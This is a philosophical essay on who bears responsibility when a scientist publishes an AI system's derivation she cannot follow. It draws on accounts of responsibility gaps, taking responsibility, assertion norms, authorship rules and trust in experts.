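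The chemist could not have checked the derivation, so she did not fail to check it in any sense that matters. Montminy (2016) argues in *Doing One's Reasonable Best* that a wrongdoer is to blame if and only if the wrong results from underperformance, meaning a failure to do what he can to act morally. The chemist could study the system's record and choose her wording. If she did not study the record carefully enough, she did fail to check something. If she studied it and then wrote as though the claim were established, she is at fault for the assertion.

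If no human could check the claim, asserting it flatly is even harder to defend. We can know that a system is right 70 times in 100 only because someone could eventually tell which of the hundred findings held up. When the system produces claims that nobody can test, its record comes entirely from other claims that people could test, and the signer has to guess whether it carries over. She would still not be at fault if she published the result as a conjecture and stated its origin.

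David Resnik's view that we cannot take moral responsibility for what we do not understand therefore needs qualifying. The chemist doesn't understand the derivation, but she understands that she is vouching for something she can't follow, and that is enough to make her blameworthy if vouching for it was wrong.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn after leaving the factory create a responsibility gap. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what such a machine will do, so neither has the control that responsibility requires. In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. He imagined one that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and asked whom we could hold responsible. The programmers did not intend the bombing and could not have predicted it, the commander did not control the machine's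 choice of target, and punishing the machine makes no sense.

The mistake in the chemist's derivation fits this pattern. The engineers who built the system did not foresee it, she could not detect it, and the system is not something anyone can sensibly blame. Daniel Tigard denies that such gaps exist, in a 2021 paper titled *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, partly on the ground that responsibility takes several forms and we can usually locate some of them. A simpler reply is that somebody chose to use a machine whose behaviour they could not predict, and can be to blame for that. On this reply there is a gap for the derivation but not for the endorsement. (Some philosophers would let a person close a gap by volunteering to take responsibility.)

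If the chemist printed the record, worded the claim carefully and was merely unlucky, nobody is to blame for the error. That isn't obviously a problem. A careful survey can draw an unrepresentative sample, and people don't usually look for someone to blame.

It would be a problem if an institution could produce many errors and be blameless for every one. Suppose a company releases 500 results from the chemist's system, each as an established finding. It does not know which are false, but at the system's usual rate about 150 of them will be. Philosophers disagree about how specific foresight must be, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some think a person must foresee the very kind of harm that occurs, while others think it is enough to foresee that someone may come to harm. On either view, the company has a weak excuse, because it should expect some of the findings to be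 false.

### Blame for the error or only for the risk

Two chemists use the same system, are each 70% confident, and each sign a claim without hedging it. One claim is true and the other is false. Is the chemist who signed the false claim more to blame?

Philosophers usually approach the question of when ignorance excuses through cases in which carelessness leads to harm later. *In Defense of Moderation* (Goodrich 2023) describes a lifeguard who slips out of a training session for a cigarette, knowing that she may miss something important. She misses the part about resuscitating infants. Later she pulls a drowning baby from a pool and uses the adult procedure, and the baby dies. She is to blame for slipping out, but is she also to blame for the failed rescue? Holly Smith distinguishes three answers. The Conservative says that culpable ignorance is no excuse for the later act, the Moderate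 that it is a partial excuse, and the Liberal that it is a full one. The Liberal argues that the lifeguard was doing her best to save the baby and that nothing about her motives at that moment deserves blame.

This argument does little to excuse the chemist. The lifeguard took her risk in the training session and did the harm later, in a well-meant act at the pool. The chemist took the risk and published the false claim with a single signature, so there is no later act to excuse.

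The second chemist can still say that she was unlucky. Holly Smith concluded in 1983 that Conservatives and Moderates could defend their positions only by accepting moral luck, the idea that outcomes affect how much a person is to blame. Smith now thinks that even moral luck doesn't fully support them and that no argument does. If outcomes make no difference to blame, the two chemists are equally blameworthy. Goodrich defends the Moderate by arguing that an act's wrongness is enough to ground blame and that good motives matter only as a possible excuse. If publishing a falsehood is wrong in the relevant sense, a theory like his leaves room to blame the second chemist for the falsehood as well as for the risk.

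The case for equal blame seems stronger here, because the two made the same decision on the same evidence. The second chemist does have to correct the record and write to the laboratory that lost a year, and she should feel bad about it, as Rosen thinks a careful driver may feel miserable about injuring a pedestrian through no fault of his own. But she would owe the correction even if she had been blameless. And the first chemist was just as reckless, although nobody is likely to complain to her about a claim that turned out to be true. If a hundred chemists sign this way and people criticize only those whose claims fail, about seventy will never hear that they did anything wrong.

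## Whether responsibility can be taken on by declaring it

When OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company took responsibility for the correctness of its results, the spokesperson may have been reporting a responsibility that OpenAI already had, or trying to create a new one. Words can create duties. For example, I have no duty to feed my neighbour's cat until I promise to. Philosophers call the ability to create duties in this way a normative power. Some of them think that "I take responsibility" works similarly, though they disagree about what the speaker then owes.

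People also say they take responsibility when they are not creating any new duty. *Moral Entanglement* (Goetze 2021) distinguishes three uses of the phrase. A person may be accepting that something was her fault. She may be carrying out duties she already has, like a politician who apologises for an offensive joke. Or she may be assuming new duties, as when someone takes responsibility for the department's coffee machine and her colleagues can then complain if it is dirty. An endorser who says she takes responsibility for a claim could mean any of these.

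### Accepting blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, consider Sparrow's autonomous weapon, which bombs soldiers who have surrendered. They agree with Sparrow that simply assigning the blame to a commander is unfair, but they think a commander could volunteer to take it. Before anyone deployed the weapons, a general or president would accept blame and punishment for whatever the weapons did, even if this agreement were her only connection to it. Champagne and Tonkens call this "blank check" responsibility.

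The volunteer must be senior enough, know that the weapons act autonomously, and agree freely. In return, she gets the prestige of her office and any praise for what the weapons do. Accepting the blame would be a condition of holding the office, and if nobody were willing, the weapons should not be used. Champagne and Tonkens, who don't endorse using the weapons in any case, compare the arrangement to a ship's captain who accepts blame for her officers' actions, and to a patient who consents to the risks of a procedure.

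Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, objects that blame requires fault. If the commander took every precaution and had good reason to use the weapon, blaming her is inappropriate even if she volunteered. If she was careless, people can blame her whether or not she volunteered.

The objection also applies to the chemist. Suppose she publishes the system's record, words her claim carefully and adds "blame me if this is wrong", and the claim turns out to be wrong. Her readers can see that she did nothing to deserve blame, and her invitation gives them no grounds for it. If she had hidden the record, they could have blamed her even without the invitation.

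Champagne and Tonkens can reply that consent makes the arrangement fair, and it does seem to make some burdens fair. If I agree to pay my brother's parking fines, the city can reasonably take my money, but he is still the one who parked illegally. The chemist could likewise agree to give up a prize if her claim fails, and nobody would have to think worse of her for losing it.

Kiener doubts that even this much works for commanders. Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, usually covers minor offences that carry little stigma and usually falls on whoever profits from the risk. A commander could be held liable for a massacre, and she isn't the main person who profits from the weapon. She also can't foresee what she is agreeing to. Giving her more freedom to refuse would make the arrangement fairer, but also make it more likely that nobody accepts.

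These points are weaker in the chemist's case, because she accepts a known risk on a single claim and will get much of the credit if it is true. So she can probably take on a penalty by agreeing to it, but she can't take on blame that way.

### Responsibility at the edge of one's agency

Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think badly of the driver if he merely pointed out, correctly, that it wasn't his fault. In *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency*, Enoch (2011) explains our reaction by saying that the driver is not responsible for the injury but may have a duty to take responsibility for it, and that he becomes responsible by doing so.

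This power has limits. A person is responsible for his own actions whether or not he says so. Enoch cannot take responsibility for Thomas Jefferson's owning slaves, because that is too far from anything Enoch does. He uses the term "penumbral agency" for what lies between these extremes, including the actions of one's young children or one's country, and the uncontrolled consequences of what one does. As Goetze explains the view, someone who takes responsibility for these acquires duties to apologise, try to put things right and, where appropriate, offer a justification.

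Elinor Mason's 2019 account also lets people take on blame, but it is narrower because it mainly concerns close relationships. Boll (2024), in *The Pluralist View of Taking Responsibility*, groups it with work by Susan Wolf and Joseph Raz on why people take responsibility for accidents when they are not at fault. If I forget something important to my partner through a mere lapse, I can accept her blame instead of pleading that I meant no harm, to show her that I take my commitments to her seriously. An author's relationship with an unknown reader is much less close, so it is harder to see why the reader would need this kind of reassurance, though a long-standing collaborator might.

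Goetze thinks that Enoch has often added an unnecessary step. If the driver should visit the injured child in hospital, he does wrong by not visiting, and we don't need to add that he first failed to take on a duty to visit. Enoch had anticipated this view and objected that it cannot distinguish a driver who never comes from one who comes once and then stops. For Enoch, only the driver who came once took responsibility, and he then failed to live up to it. Goetze answers that he can distinguish them too, because the driver who came once did part of what he owed and the other did none.

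Goetze holds that what a person owes depends on how closely her identity and agency are connected with what went wrong, a connection he calls moral entanglement. If the connection is weak, she may owe nothing, or only have a duty to take on new duties. If it is stronger, she already has those duties, and if it is very strong, she may be at fault. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) applies this to people who develop autonomous systems. They choose the training data and decide when training is finished, so their agency is connected with the system's behaviour. If the system does harm, they may owe an apology, compensation, an explanation and changes to the system, even though they are not to blame.

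Goetze seems right about some of the chemist's duties and Enoch about others. As an author, she already has to correct the paper and see that questions get investigated, so announcing these duties adds nothing. But authors don't normally owe money to laboratories that build on their work, so if she offers to pay for another laboratory's repeat experiments should the claim fail, she takes on a new duty. A chemist who had nothing to do with the paper could make the same offer, but his apology for the error would make no more sense than Enoch's apology for Jefferson.

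### Kiener's power to become answerable

Kiener keeps the idea that a person can make herself responsible at will, but removes blame and punishment from it. She takes on a duty to explain to those harmed what happened. She may also acquire duties to apologise, to find out how they are, and to take steps to prevent a repetition. Kiener calls this answerability, though Shoemaker and Smith would not, because they think a person is answerable only for things connected with her own judgment. Kiener drops that requirement. On his account, a person can also take on answerability after the harm has occurred.

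Kiener's main argument compares taking responsibility to promising. The philosopher David Owens holds that people can bind themselves by promises because it is good for us to have some control over what others owe us. Kiener thinks that people who suffer harm have a similar interest. They want someone to owe them an explanation, rather than just happening to get one, and they want to be able to release that person from the obligation. If an AI system has done the harm and nobody yet owes them anything, only someone who volunteers to take responsibility can give them this.

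Kiener rejects the objection that volunteering is redundant because the victims' need already creates the duty. Wanting someone to have a duty, as I might want my neighbour to have a duty to paint my house, doesn't give them one. Even where need does create a duty, a declaration can make it more definite, and the victims then know whom to approach. This is useful in science, where a laboratory that has lost a year to a false claim may face six co-authors, a journal and a software company, each of whom could reasonably refer it to another.

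Only people involved in developing or using the system can volunteer to take responsibility, partly because they can explain what happened. Their closeness to the outcome and their contribution to it both matter. The chemist was close to the publication, and the developers contributed more to the derivation.

She is therefore eligible, but she can still explain only her reliance on the system. She doesn't learn what was wrong with the derivation by making herself answerable for it. Kiener could say that a surgeon can usefully explain how an operation with a robot went wrong without understanding the robot's software. That seems fair for an operation, but readers of a scientific paper most want its content explained, so she leaves out more of what she owes than the surgeon does.

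A promise to correct the paper, retract it or pay compensation doesn't have this problem, because she can keep it without understanding the claim. A shopkeeper can guarantee a kettle without knowing how the thermostat works, because he is promising a refund if the kettle fails. Similarly, nobody can promise that a theorem is true, since it already is or isn't, but they can promise to do certain things if it turns out to be false. OpenAI's sentence makes sense as a guarantee, though it doesn't specify a remedy.

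### Undeserved blame, shielded institutions and empty promises

Taking on duties of repair avoids most of the worry about undeserved blame. Tannenbaum (2018), in *Moral Responsibility without Wrongdoing or Blame*, describes Mary, who sets out in good time to collect a neighbour from the airport but forgets that roadworks have started. She arrives so late that the neighbour has paid for a taxi. Tannenbaum thinks Mary did nothing wrong and deserves no blame, but has something to make up for. An author can accept a similar duty without admitting fault. Her colleagues might still take the offer as an admission, so it would help to say whether she means it as one.

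A more troubling objection is that a volunteer may shield the people who had control. Champagne and Tonkens say their mechanism resembles scapegoating, and rely on informed consent to make it fair. But people consent for bad reasons, like the employees Goetze mentions who take the blame for their boss's failures out of servility or fear of demotion. A postdoc whose contract is up for renewal might well "volunteer" to be the responsible author on a paper that his professor insisted on publishing. He would be close to a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system he barely controlled.

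The book chapter *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that institutions, not the technology, cause AI accountability gaps through deliberate or negligent choices. If so, someone who volunteers to take responsibility may be helping the institution that created the gap. Suppose the company behind the chemist's system had counted only the easier problems in its record of 70 successes. Her statement that she takes full responsibility would help the company by drawing blame away from it.

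The usual reply is that one person can take responsibility without releasing anyone else. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2025) argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, not a gap, which fits this reply well. But in his 2022 paper, he suggests that people who deny that gaps exist could think of taking responsibility as transferring it from a group, whose members each have an unclear share, to one main holder. This is less reassuring, because a company in this position would want exactly that transfer. The chemist can protect her readers and herself by saying what she is taking responsibility for and who controlled the rest.

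Finally, a promise may be empty because nobody can keep it. If the chemist promises to defend every step of the derivation, she is either insincere or hasn't thought about it. A promise that could be kept in principle may be just as empty if too little has been set aside to keep it. The company that releases 500 results, about 150 of them false, may promise to investigate any error that readers report. If readers eventually report all 150 and each takes a specialist two weeks, that is 300 weeks of work, so the company has not made the promise seriously if it has set aside one specialist for a few months.

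Champagne and Tonkens would say that a visible volunteer with something to lose will be careful about what she signs. They also consider the cynical objection that once she has been punished, a new volunteer will step forward and the same thing will happen again. They reply that people learn from other people's disasters. This reply is more plausible for generals than for authors, because a failed paper is much less visible than a massacre, and many more people are willing to sign a paper.

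### What an endorser can sincerely undertake

An endorser can sincerely promise only what she believes she can do. Her ability to carry out most of the duties discussed here depends less on understanding the claim than on what she has access to and authority over.

| Duty | Can she undertake it without understanding the claim? | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Explain why she relied on the source | Yes | The system's record, including its failures, and her own notes on how she used it |
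| Have questions investigated | Yes | The data and the full derivation, the ability to rerun the system, and money or colleagues for expert help |
| Correct or retract the claim | Yes, once someone competent has found the error | Authority to withdraw it, or an agreement with co-authors and the journal |
| Warn people who relied on it | Yes | A way to find and reach them |
| Apologise | Yes, for publishing it | A real connection with the publication |
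| Compensate | Yes | Her own funds, insurance or authority to commit her institution's money |
| Prevent a repetition | Partly | Control over her own use of the system; only its developers can change the system itself |
| Accept a penalty | Yes, though she cannot make herself deserve blame | Knowledge of the risk, and real freedom to refuse |
| Justify the claim | No | Understanding of the derivation |

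She can promise to look for someone who can justify the claim, but that is a promise to investigate, and the investigation may fail if no such person exists.

Even a well-meaning endorser often lacks the powers needed to act on the responsibility she has declared. A chemist who changes universities may lose access to the raw data. If the company retires the version of the system she used, it may become impossible to rerun. One of five co-authors can ask for a retraction but may not get one if the other four object. Very few scientists could repay a laboratory for a lost year out of their own salary. A journal can retract the paper over her objections, but it usually can't reanalyse data it has never held. The company could compensate the laboratory, rerun the system and change it.

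She can arrange some of this before she signs. She can deposit the data and the system's full output somewhere that doesn't depend on her job, and get her co-authors to agree in writing on the grounds for withdrawal. If the company won't let her keep the output, she shouldn't promise to have it investigated.

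## Whether an author must be able to defend the claim

The chemist can take on nearly every duty of a responsible author, but she cannot justify the claim. If signing a paper commits every author to justifying its claims, she should not sign, even if she is willing to investigate, correct and compensate. Whether signing does commit authors to this depends on what they assert by signing, and on whether the rules for ordinary assertion also apply to scientific papers.

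### What people take on when they assert something

The best-known rule comes from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who holds that one should assert something only if one knows it. The chemist breaks this rule because a 70% chance of being right is not knowledge, even if the claim turns out to be true. Her promises about what she will do later cannot change what she knew when she signed.

Other philosophers define assertion by the consequences the speaker risks. Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, traces one version to Charles Sanders Peirce, who compared assertions to sworn affidavits. The speaker accepts a penalty if the statement is false, which outside a courtroom is usually damage to her reputation for truthfulness. The chemist can accept that too. But Shapiro objects that accepting a penalty doesn't clearly oblige a person to give reasons. A detective who offers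 to eat his hat if Smith is innocent can answer a request for evidence with "Just wait and you'll see", an answer few referees would accept from an author.

*Asserting* (Brandom 2019, first published in 1983) treats giving reasons as part of what asserting is. A person who asserts a claim permits others to rely on it and commits herself to justifying it if someone challenges it. People who repeat the claim can refer challenges back to her. If she fails to meet a challenge, they lose that right and must defend the claim themselves. In Shapiro's formulation, a speaker facing a proper challenge can support the claim, show that the challenge fails, or retract. One way to support the claim is to defer to someone else who has asserted it.

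When the critic objects to the ninth step of the derivation, the chemist can retract, but she can't show that he is wrong. If a human colleague had done the derivation, she could refer the critic to that colleague, who would owe him an answer. Deferring works because the responsibility passes to someone who can bear it. COPE refuses to accept AI systems as authors because they cannot take responsibility, and if that is right, the chemist has nobody to defer to. She can say where the derivation came from, but she still has to answer the objection herself.

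Brandom also requires speakers to understand what they assert, which means knowing what would justify it and what would follow from it. A parrot that reliably says "It's getting warmer" above 80 degrees asserts nothing. The chemist differs from the parrot because she knows what sort of evidence would count against her claim and what it implies about similar compounds. A press officer who announces the solution of a problem in group theory without knowing what a group is is more like the parrot.

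### Experts who repeat a colleague's conclusion

If the system had been right in 999 of 1,000 comparable cases, many people would say that the chemist knows the claim is true, although only second-hand. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued in 2011 that such second-hand knowledge may not entitle an expert to assert the claim.

Lackey's main example is Matilda, an oncologist whose patient Derek has had an ultrasound and an MRI. The results arrive on her day off, and Nancy, a competent medical student, reviews them. Nancy has time to tell Matilda only that Derek has pancreatic cancer, and Matilda tells Derek. The diagnosis is right and Nancy is reliable, so Matilda knows it. Lackey calls this isolated second-hand knowledge, because Matilda has only Nancy's word for it and knows almost nothing else relevant. In her view, Matilda should not flatly give Derek the diagnosis, since a specialist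 ought to be able to explain it at least in part. Carter and Gordon (2011), in *Norms of Assertion*, think that such cases call for a kind of understanding rather than knowledge.

In *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, Bird and Hills (2024) think that Matilda does nothing wrong. They argue that Lackey's rule has absurd results. It would allow Matilda to say that Nancy knows Derek has cancer, and that whatever Nancy knows is true, but not that Derek has cancer. It would also rule out much ordinary science. In one of their examples, a physicist called Fabiola has one team establish *p* by experiment and another prove that *p* implies *q*. She then announces *q* to the press without checking either result. She could have checked them, but it would have taken weeks, and she would probably have been less reliable than her teams.

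Bird and Hills seem right about Fabiola, but people on her teams had examined the evidence, and a critic could go to them. Bird and Hills's haematologist, Sarah, is closer to the chemist, because laboratories like hers increasingly use automated systems to analyse blood. The laboratory sends Sarah only the result in straightforward cases, since she would reach the same conclusion from the data, but in difficult cases it sends her the data to interpret herself. The chemist, by contrast, gets both easy and hard findings from her system and can't interpret the derivation of either.

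Bird and Hills also accept that people can sometimes expect more of an expert. In another of Lackey's examples, a NASA manager whose job was to monitor the *Challenger* space shuttle tells a congressional committee that a failed O-ring seal caused the disaster. He is repeating what a co-worker told him that morning, and Bird and Hills agree that he lets the committee down. They then imagine an engineer who says the same thing as a passing example at a hearing about nuclear reactors. She also relies on her colleagues' word, but she does nothing wrong. They think the difference is that the committee had invited the manager to use his expertise on that very question. By the same reasoning, the chemist can repeat other people's results in her introduction, but her readers can expect more of her on the central claim.

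### Publishing a claim without believing it

Scientists often publish conclusions that they don't know to be true, and Dang and Bright (2021) defend this practice in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*. Their main example is the physicist William Henry Bragg, who argued in print from 1907 that X-rays and gamma rays consist mainly of particles, each a positive and a negative charge bound together. The theory was false, and Bragg knew from corresponding with his chief critic, Charles Barkla, that the evidence as a whole was against it. In 1910 he told a colleague privately that it was merely the best model anyone could devise at the time.

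Dang and Bright think Bragg behaved properly, and they argue that a successful science needs people to do what he did. Researchers have to divide up the possible approaches, so they will often publish contradictory conclusions. Bragg worked with high-energy X-rays and Barkla with low-energy ones, and physicists learned from the conflict between their results. A rule against publishing falsehoods would have excluded both men's theories. Requiring authors to be justified in their conclusions, given everything they know, would also exclude too much, because a scientist who knows how often findings in her field fail may have good reason to doubt her own. She shouldn't have to believe her conclusion either, because then she could keep publishing only if she stayed ignorant of that history or thought she was an exception to it.

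Dang and Bright propose a weaker rule. An author may publish a conclusion if she would be justified in believing it based only on the evidence she gathered by her field's proper methods and the earlier literature that the field expects her to consult. The rule covers claims that scientists address to other scientists, not advice to governments or the public.

This helps the chemist with her 30% chance of error, provided her field accepts an AI system's record as a proper basis for a conclusion. But it doesn't show that she needn't be able to defend the claim. Bragg didn't believe his theory, but he could argue for it, and did so with Barkla in a long series of letters to *Nature*. The chemist thinks her claim is probably true but can't argue for it. If doubtful claims are worth publishing because other people can then scrutinise them, she can help by printing the whole derivation, but her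 critics would have nobody to argue with. They might drop a good idea at the first objection, or spend months on an objection that someone who understood the derivation could have answered in an afternoon.

### Levy's three options

Levy approaches the question through the rule against listing AI systems as authors. He takes COPE to mean that AI systems cannot answer for a paper, that is, assert its conclusions and stand behind them as the product of reliable methods. He agrees, but thinks that many human authors can't do this either.

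1. If authorship requires people to answer for a paper, then each author must be able to answer for the whole of it.
2. Many of the people whom journals list as authors can't do this, and for a growing number of important papers nobody can.
3. So either authorship does not require people to answer for the whole paper, or scientific papers have far fewer authors than we think.

The claim that many authors can't answer for their papers rests on what Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla call radically collaborative research. A doctor at one site of an international trial may have expertise that nobody else in the group has, yet be unable to judge the rest of the study. Levy reports Kukla's point that ghostwriters sometimes seem no worse placed to take responsibility for a paper than its official authors. Levy thinks that even some ICMJE member journals list authors who fail the committee's own criteria.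 The accountability criterion would be easier to meet if authors only had to ensure that someone investigates any questions, but Levy finds this reading too weak, since a research coordinator who had no part in the study could do that better.

Journals could drop the requirement and list anyone who makes a substantial intellectual contribution. Levy thinks they might then have to admit that some AI systems are already authors. Journals could instead enforce the requirement and create a lesser status, "authorship-lite", for people who contribute but can't vouch for the whole paper. Many collaborative papers would then have no full authors. Or journals could ask each author to answer only for her own contribution. This would change current practice least, and it would still exclude AI systems, which can't answer even for their own part.

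Levy's argument shows that journals don't apply their rule, but that is no reason by itself to think the rule is wrong. An early version of the ICMJE criteria, quoted in Miller's *Holding Large Language Models to Account*, said that an author "can defend the content of the article". Someone who favours enforcement could say that this was right and that lists of authors have grown too long. But a critic of a large trial usually loses little if no single author can defend all of it. He can take an objection about the statistics to the statistician and one about the scans to the radiologist. He needs somebody who can answer for the part he is criticising, and the local requirement would give him that.

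Miller rejects COPE's premise that AI systems can't take responsibility. He argues that a system capable of real scientific contributions must be using language, which involves following rules and sometimes breaking them, so it can be held responsible for its mistakes. He adds that chatbots already defend what they write and apologise for errors. If defending a claim only meant producing relevant replies to critics, the AI system might well be a better author of the derivation than the chemist. But nobody can hold the system to its replies, so it may have no obligation to defend the claim. The chemist may take on that obligation by signing, even if she is unable to meet it.

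### Authorial warrant

In *When disclosure rules are not enough*, Mirończuk develops the local option. He uses the term "authorial warrant" for a contributor's capacity to understand, justify and defend the specific claims in her contribution. She can test whether she has it by trying to reconstruct the reasoning behind those claims.

1. A person is responsible for a scientific claim in substance, and not merely in name, only if she has enough access to the reasons on which it depends.
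2. She has enough access only if she can understand, justify and defend the claim without treating a model's output as sufficient justification.
3. Responsible authors are responsible in substance for the claims in their own contributions.
4. So they need authorial warrant for those claims, though not for the paper as a whole.

Authors can still delegate some of the work. Mirończuk calls it routine delegation when an author has a model collect possible references, reads each one herself and does not assume the list is complete. It becomes cognitive delegation if she lets the model's output determine which sources, methods or interpretations count. He allows this too, as long as she evaluates the output appropriately, even if she could not produce it from scratch.

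*Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* sets a similar standard. The responsible person must understand the essential chain of evidence and inference, but doesn't have to reproduce every technical step. The framework also includes a formal condition for any claim *g*:

P(*g*) = 1 only if V(*g*) = 1 and R(*g*) is not empty.

P(*g*) = 1 means the authors present the claim as scientifically warranted, and V(*g*) = 1 means they have completed the human-controlled checking the claim requires. R(*g*) is the set of people who take responsibility for presenting the claim. The chemist can put herself in R(*g*) by signing. But nobody has examined the derivation, so V(*g*) stays at 0 and she may not present the claim as warranted.

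Mirończuk's argument depends mostly on the premise that people who lack access to the reasons for a claim are responsible for it in name only. The chemist has grounds to reject this as too sweeping, because she is answerable for relying on the system and has to correct the paper if it is wrong. Mirończuk could reply that he means responsibility for the claim, not for the decision to publish it. When a referee asks why the authors used one method and not another, someone who delegated the choice without understanding it has no basis for an answer. On this narrower reading, he seems right about the chemist. But he would need a further argument to show that nobody should publish a claim for which they are responsible only in the way she is.

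### When the AI system produced the central claim

A local requirement works well when a paper's authors can together answer for all of it. Suppose the chemist designed the study and took the measurements, one co-author synthesised the compounds, and another ran the statistics. Each can defend their own work, but none can defend the central claim. All three still qualify under Levy's wording, which requires each author to be accountable only for their own contribution.

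Mirończuk's version closes this loophole by requiring whoever hands a task to a model to have warrant for the claims that the model's output shapes. The derivation therefore counts as part of the chemist's contribution. He also suggests that researchers ask themselves whether they can reconstruct the reasoning for their central claims and explain each analytical step, which the chemist can't do. Miller notes a similar safeguard in the early ICMJE criteria, which required every part of an article critical to its main conclusions to be attributable to at least one author. Miller uses this rule to argue for listing the AI system, but one could equally conclude that the claim shouldn't be published until a human can answer for it.

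The principle of local warrant still applies here, but it no longer makes an author's task easier. In a large trial, it excuses the radiologist from defending the statistics because a statistician can do so. It also excuses the chemist's co-authors from defending her claim, but she must still defend it herself and may be unable to, however hard she works.

She could still defend a weaker statement that gives the system's record and presents the result as a conjecture. The formal condition in *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* doesn't forbid this, because it applies only to claims that authors present as warranted.

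This solution depends on authors saying candidly where their claims come from, and few seem to. Mirończuk cites a study by He and Bu in which about 70% of journals had policies on AI models, but only about 0.1% of the full-text papers they examined from 2023 onwards explicitly disclosed using one. The rate was rising and reached 0.43% in early 2025. Other signs in the papers suggested that authors were using AI far more widely.

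### Can testing replace understanding?

People can easily test some AI output that they can't follow. Mirończuk recommends checks that suit the task, such as running tests on software, comparing its results with reference data, or weighing an interpretation against alternatives. He thinks these checks don't establish warrant but only help to show whether an author has it. He also thinks an author who uses AI-written code should be able to explain the procedure.

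This seems too strict for some kinds of work. Suppose the chemist has an AI-written program that estimates reaction rates, and she can't follow the code. She runs it on 200 artificial data sets with rates she chose herself, and it recovers every rate to within 1%. If a critic says it will fail on noisy data, she can add noise and test it. She has reasons for trusting her numbers that don't depend on what the model told her, and she can produce new ones when someone raises a new doubt. This is most of what Brandom asks of someone who makes an assertion.

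Her derivation is harder to test because it supports a new, general claim, and nobody has 200 known answers to compare it with. She can try special cases, but a false generalisation can pass many of them. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39. A researcher who tested those forty values and concluded that it always gives a prime would be wrong, since n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Someone who understood the formula could see without testing that n = 41 must fail, because 41 then divides every term.

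Experts have followed faulty proofs line by line and found them convincing, so a reader may sometimes have more reason to trust a well-tested claim than a well-explained one. But an author can use tests to answer a critic only if she can turn his objection into another test. If he says that the approximation in the ninth step of the derivation breaks down at high temperatures, the chemist may be able to calculate its error at those temperatures and tell him whether he is right. If he is, she or someone else would still need to understand the derivation to work out whether the conclusion depends on that step.

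## Whether one can have good reason to believe what only the source understands

The chemist is 70% confident of a claim that she can't defend against the critic of its ninth step. Everyone believes many things that they can't defend themselves. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists some of his own beliefs, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He has no evidence of his own for either, but argues that it is rational to hold them anyway.

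### Hardwig on believing without evidence

Suppose an expert has evidence for a claim, and a layman has none but has good reason to think that the expert does. Hardwig holds that the layman then has good reason to believe the claim too, even if he doesn't understand the evidence, can't judge it, and could never gather it himself. Hardwig, who struggled with first-year calculus, says he might never grasp the evidence for relativity however hard he worked. If that made his belief in relativity irrational, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

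Hardwig doesn't count the layman's reason for believing a claim as evidence for it, because learning that an expert has evidence for the claim doesn't strengthen the case for it. Others would say that anything that makes the claim more probable, given what the layman knows, is evidence for him, and Hardwig admits that the answer depends on what "evidence" means. He still insists that the layman's reasons depend on the expert's. People can rely on others who rely on others, but the chain has to end with someone who has the evidence.

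Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, whose teams searched millions of photographs to isolate 47 events involving charmed particles. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result had required it.

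Hardwig sees two ways to describe who knows such a result. One is to say that a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding what she knows. The other is to keep the old idea that knowing requires evidence and understanding, but treat the community as the knower. On this view, the 99 authors know the result together, though none of them knows it individually.

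In a 1991 paper, Hardwig added that scientists often can't even establish that their colleagues did their part properly, and so have to trust them. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, thinks this is the harder problem. If I know that you know something, I can infer that it is true, since nobody can know a falsehood. But if I don't know whether you did the work, I need some other basis for believing you. Kappel answers that a habit of believing certain sources without argument can give a person knowledge if the habit is discriminating and gives way when there are warning signs.

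Critics of Hardwig reply that hearers usually do have indirect evidence. People can often get confirmation from several sources or find out how often an expert has been right, as Miller and Freiman describe the objection in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*. The chemist's 70 in 100 is evidence of this kind. Boaz Miller answers that such evidence doesn't explain everything, because two scientists can have identical evidence about their colleagues' trustworthiness, yet only the one whose colleague had sound evidence gains knowledge. Similarly, if the derivation contains a serious error but the conclusion happens to be right, the chemist's belief is true by luck, even though her own evidence would be the same if the derivation were sound.

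### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Hardwig leaves the impression that laypeople's trust in experts is blind. Goldman (2001) disagrees in *Experts* and lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between two experts who contradict each other. All five have counterparts for AI systems, though some are much weaker.

| Kind of evidence | Two human experts | An AI system |
|---|---|---|
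| Their arguments | One expert rebuts every objection and the other doesn't, which a novice may notice without following the details. | It may reply fluently to every objection whether or not it is right. |
| Agreement from other experts | Useful if the others would have caught some of the errors. | Other systems may share its training data and its mistakes. |
| Appraisals by people who judge expertise | Degrees, professional accreditation, references. | Test scores, and the opinions of specialists who have tried it. |
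| Interests and biases | In a study Goldman cites, 38% of reports on cancer drugs with nonprofit funding were unfavourable, against 5% of those with drug-company funding. | Its developer has a reason to publicise the successes. |
| Track record | How often each expert has been right. | The same, if somebody independent keeps the count. |

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of the five. He points out that non-experts can compile them too, because claims can become easier to check over time. In 2000, few people could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A person who knows no astronomy can therefore learn that astronomers tend to be right. In the same way, the chemist can learn how the system's earlier findings held up when laboratories tested them.

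Agreement is less useful than it looks. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, because they would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong. In general, if X has asserted a hypothesis H, then Y's agreement is further evidence for H only if

P(Y agrees | X asserts H, and H is true) > P(Y agrees | X asserts H, and H is false).

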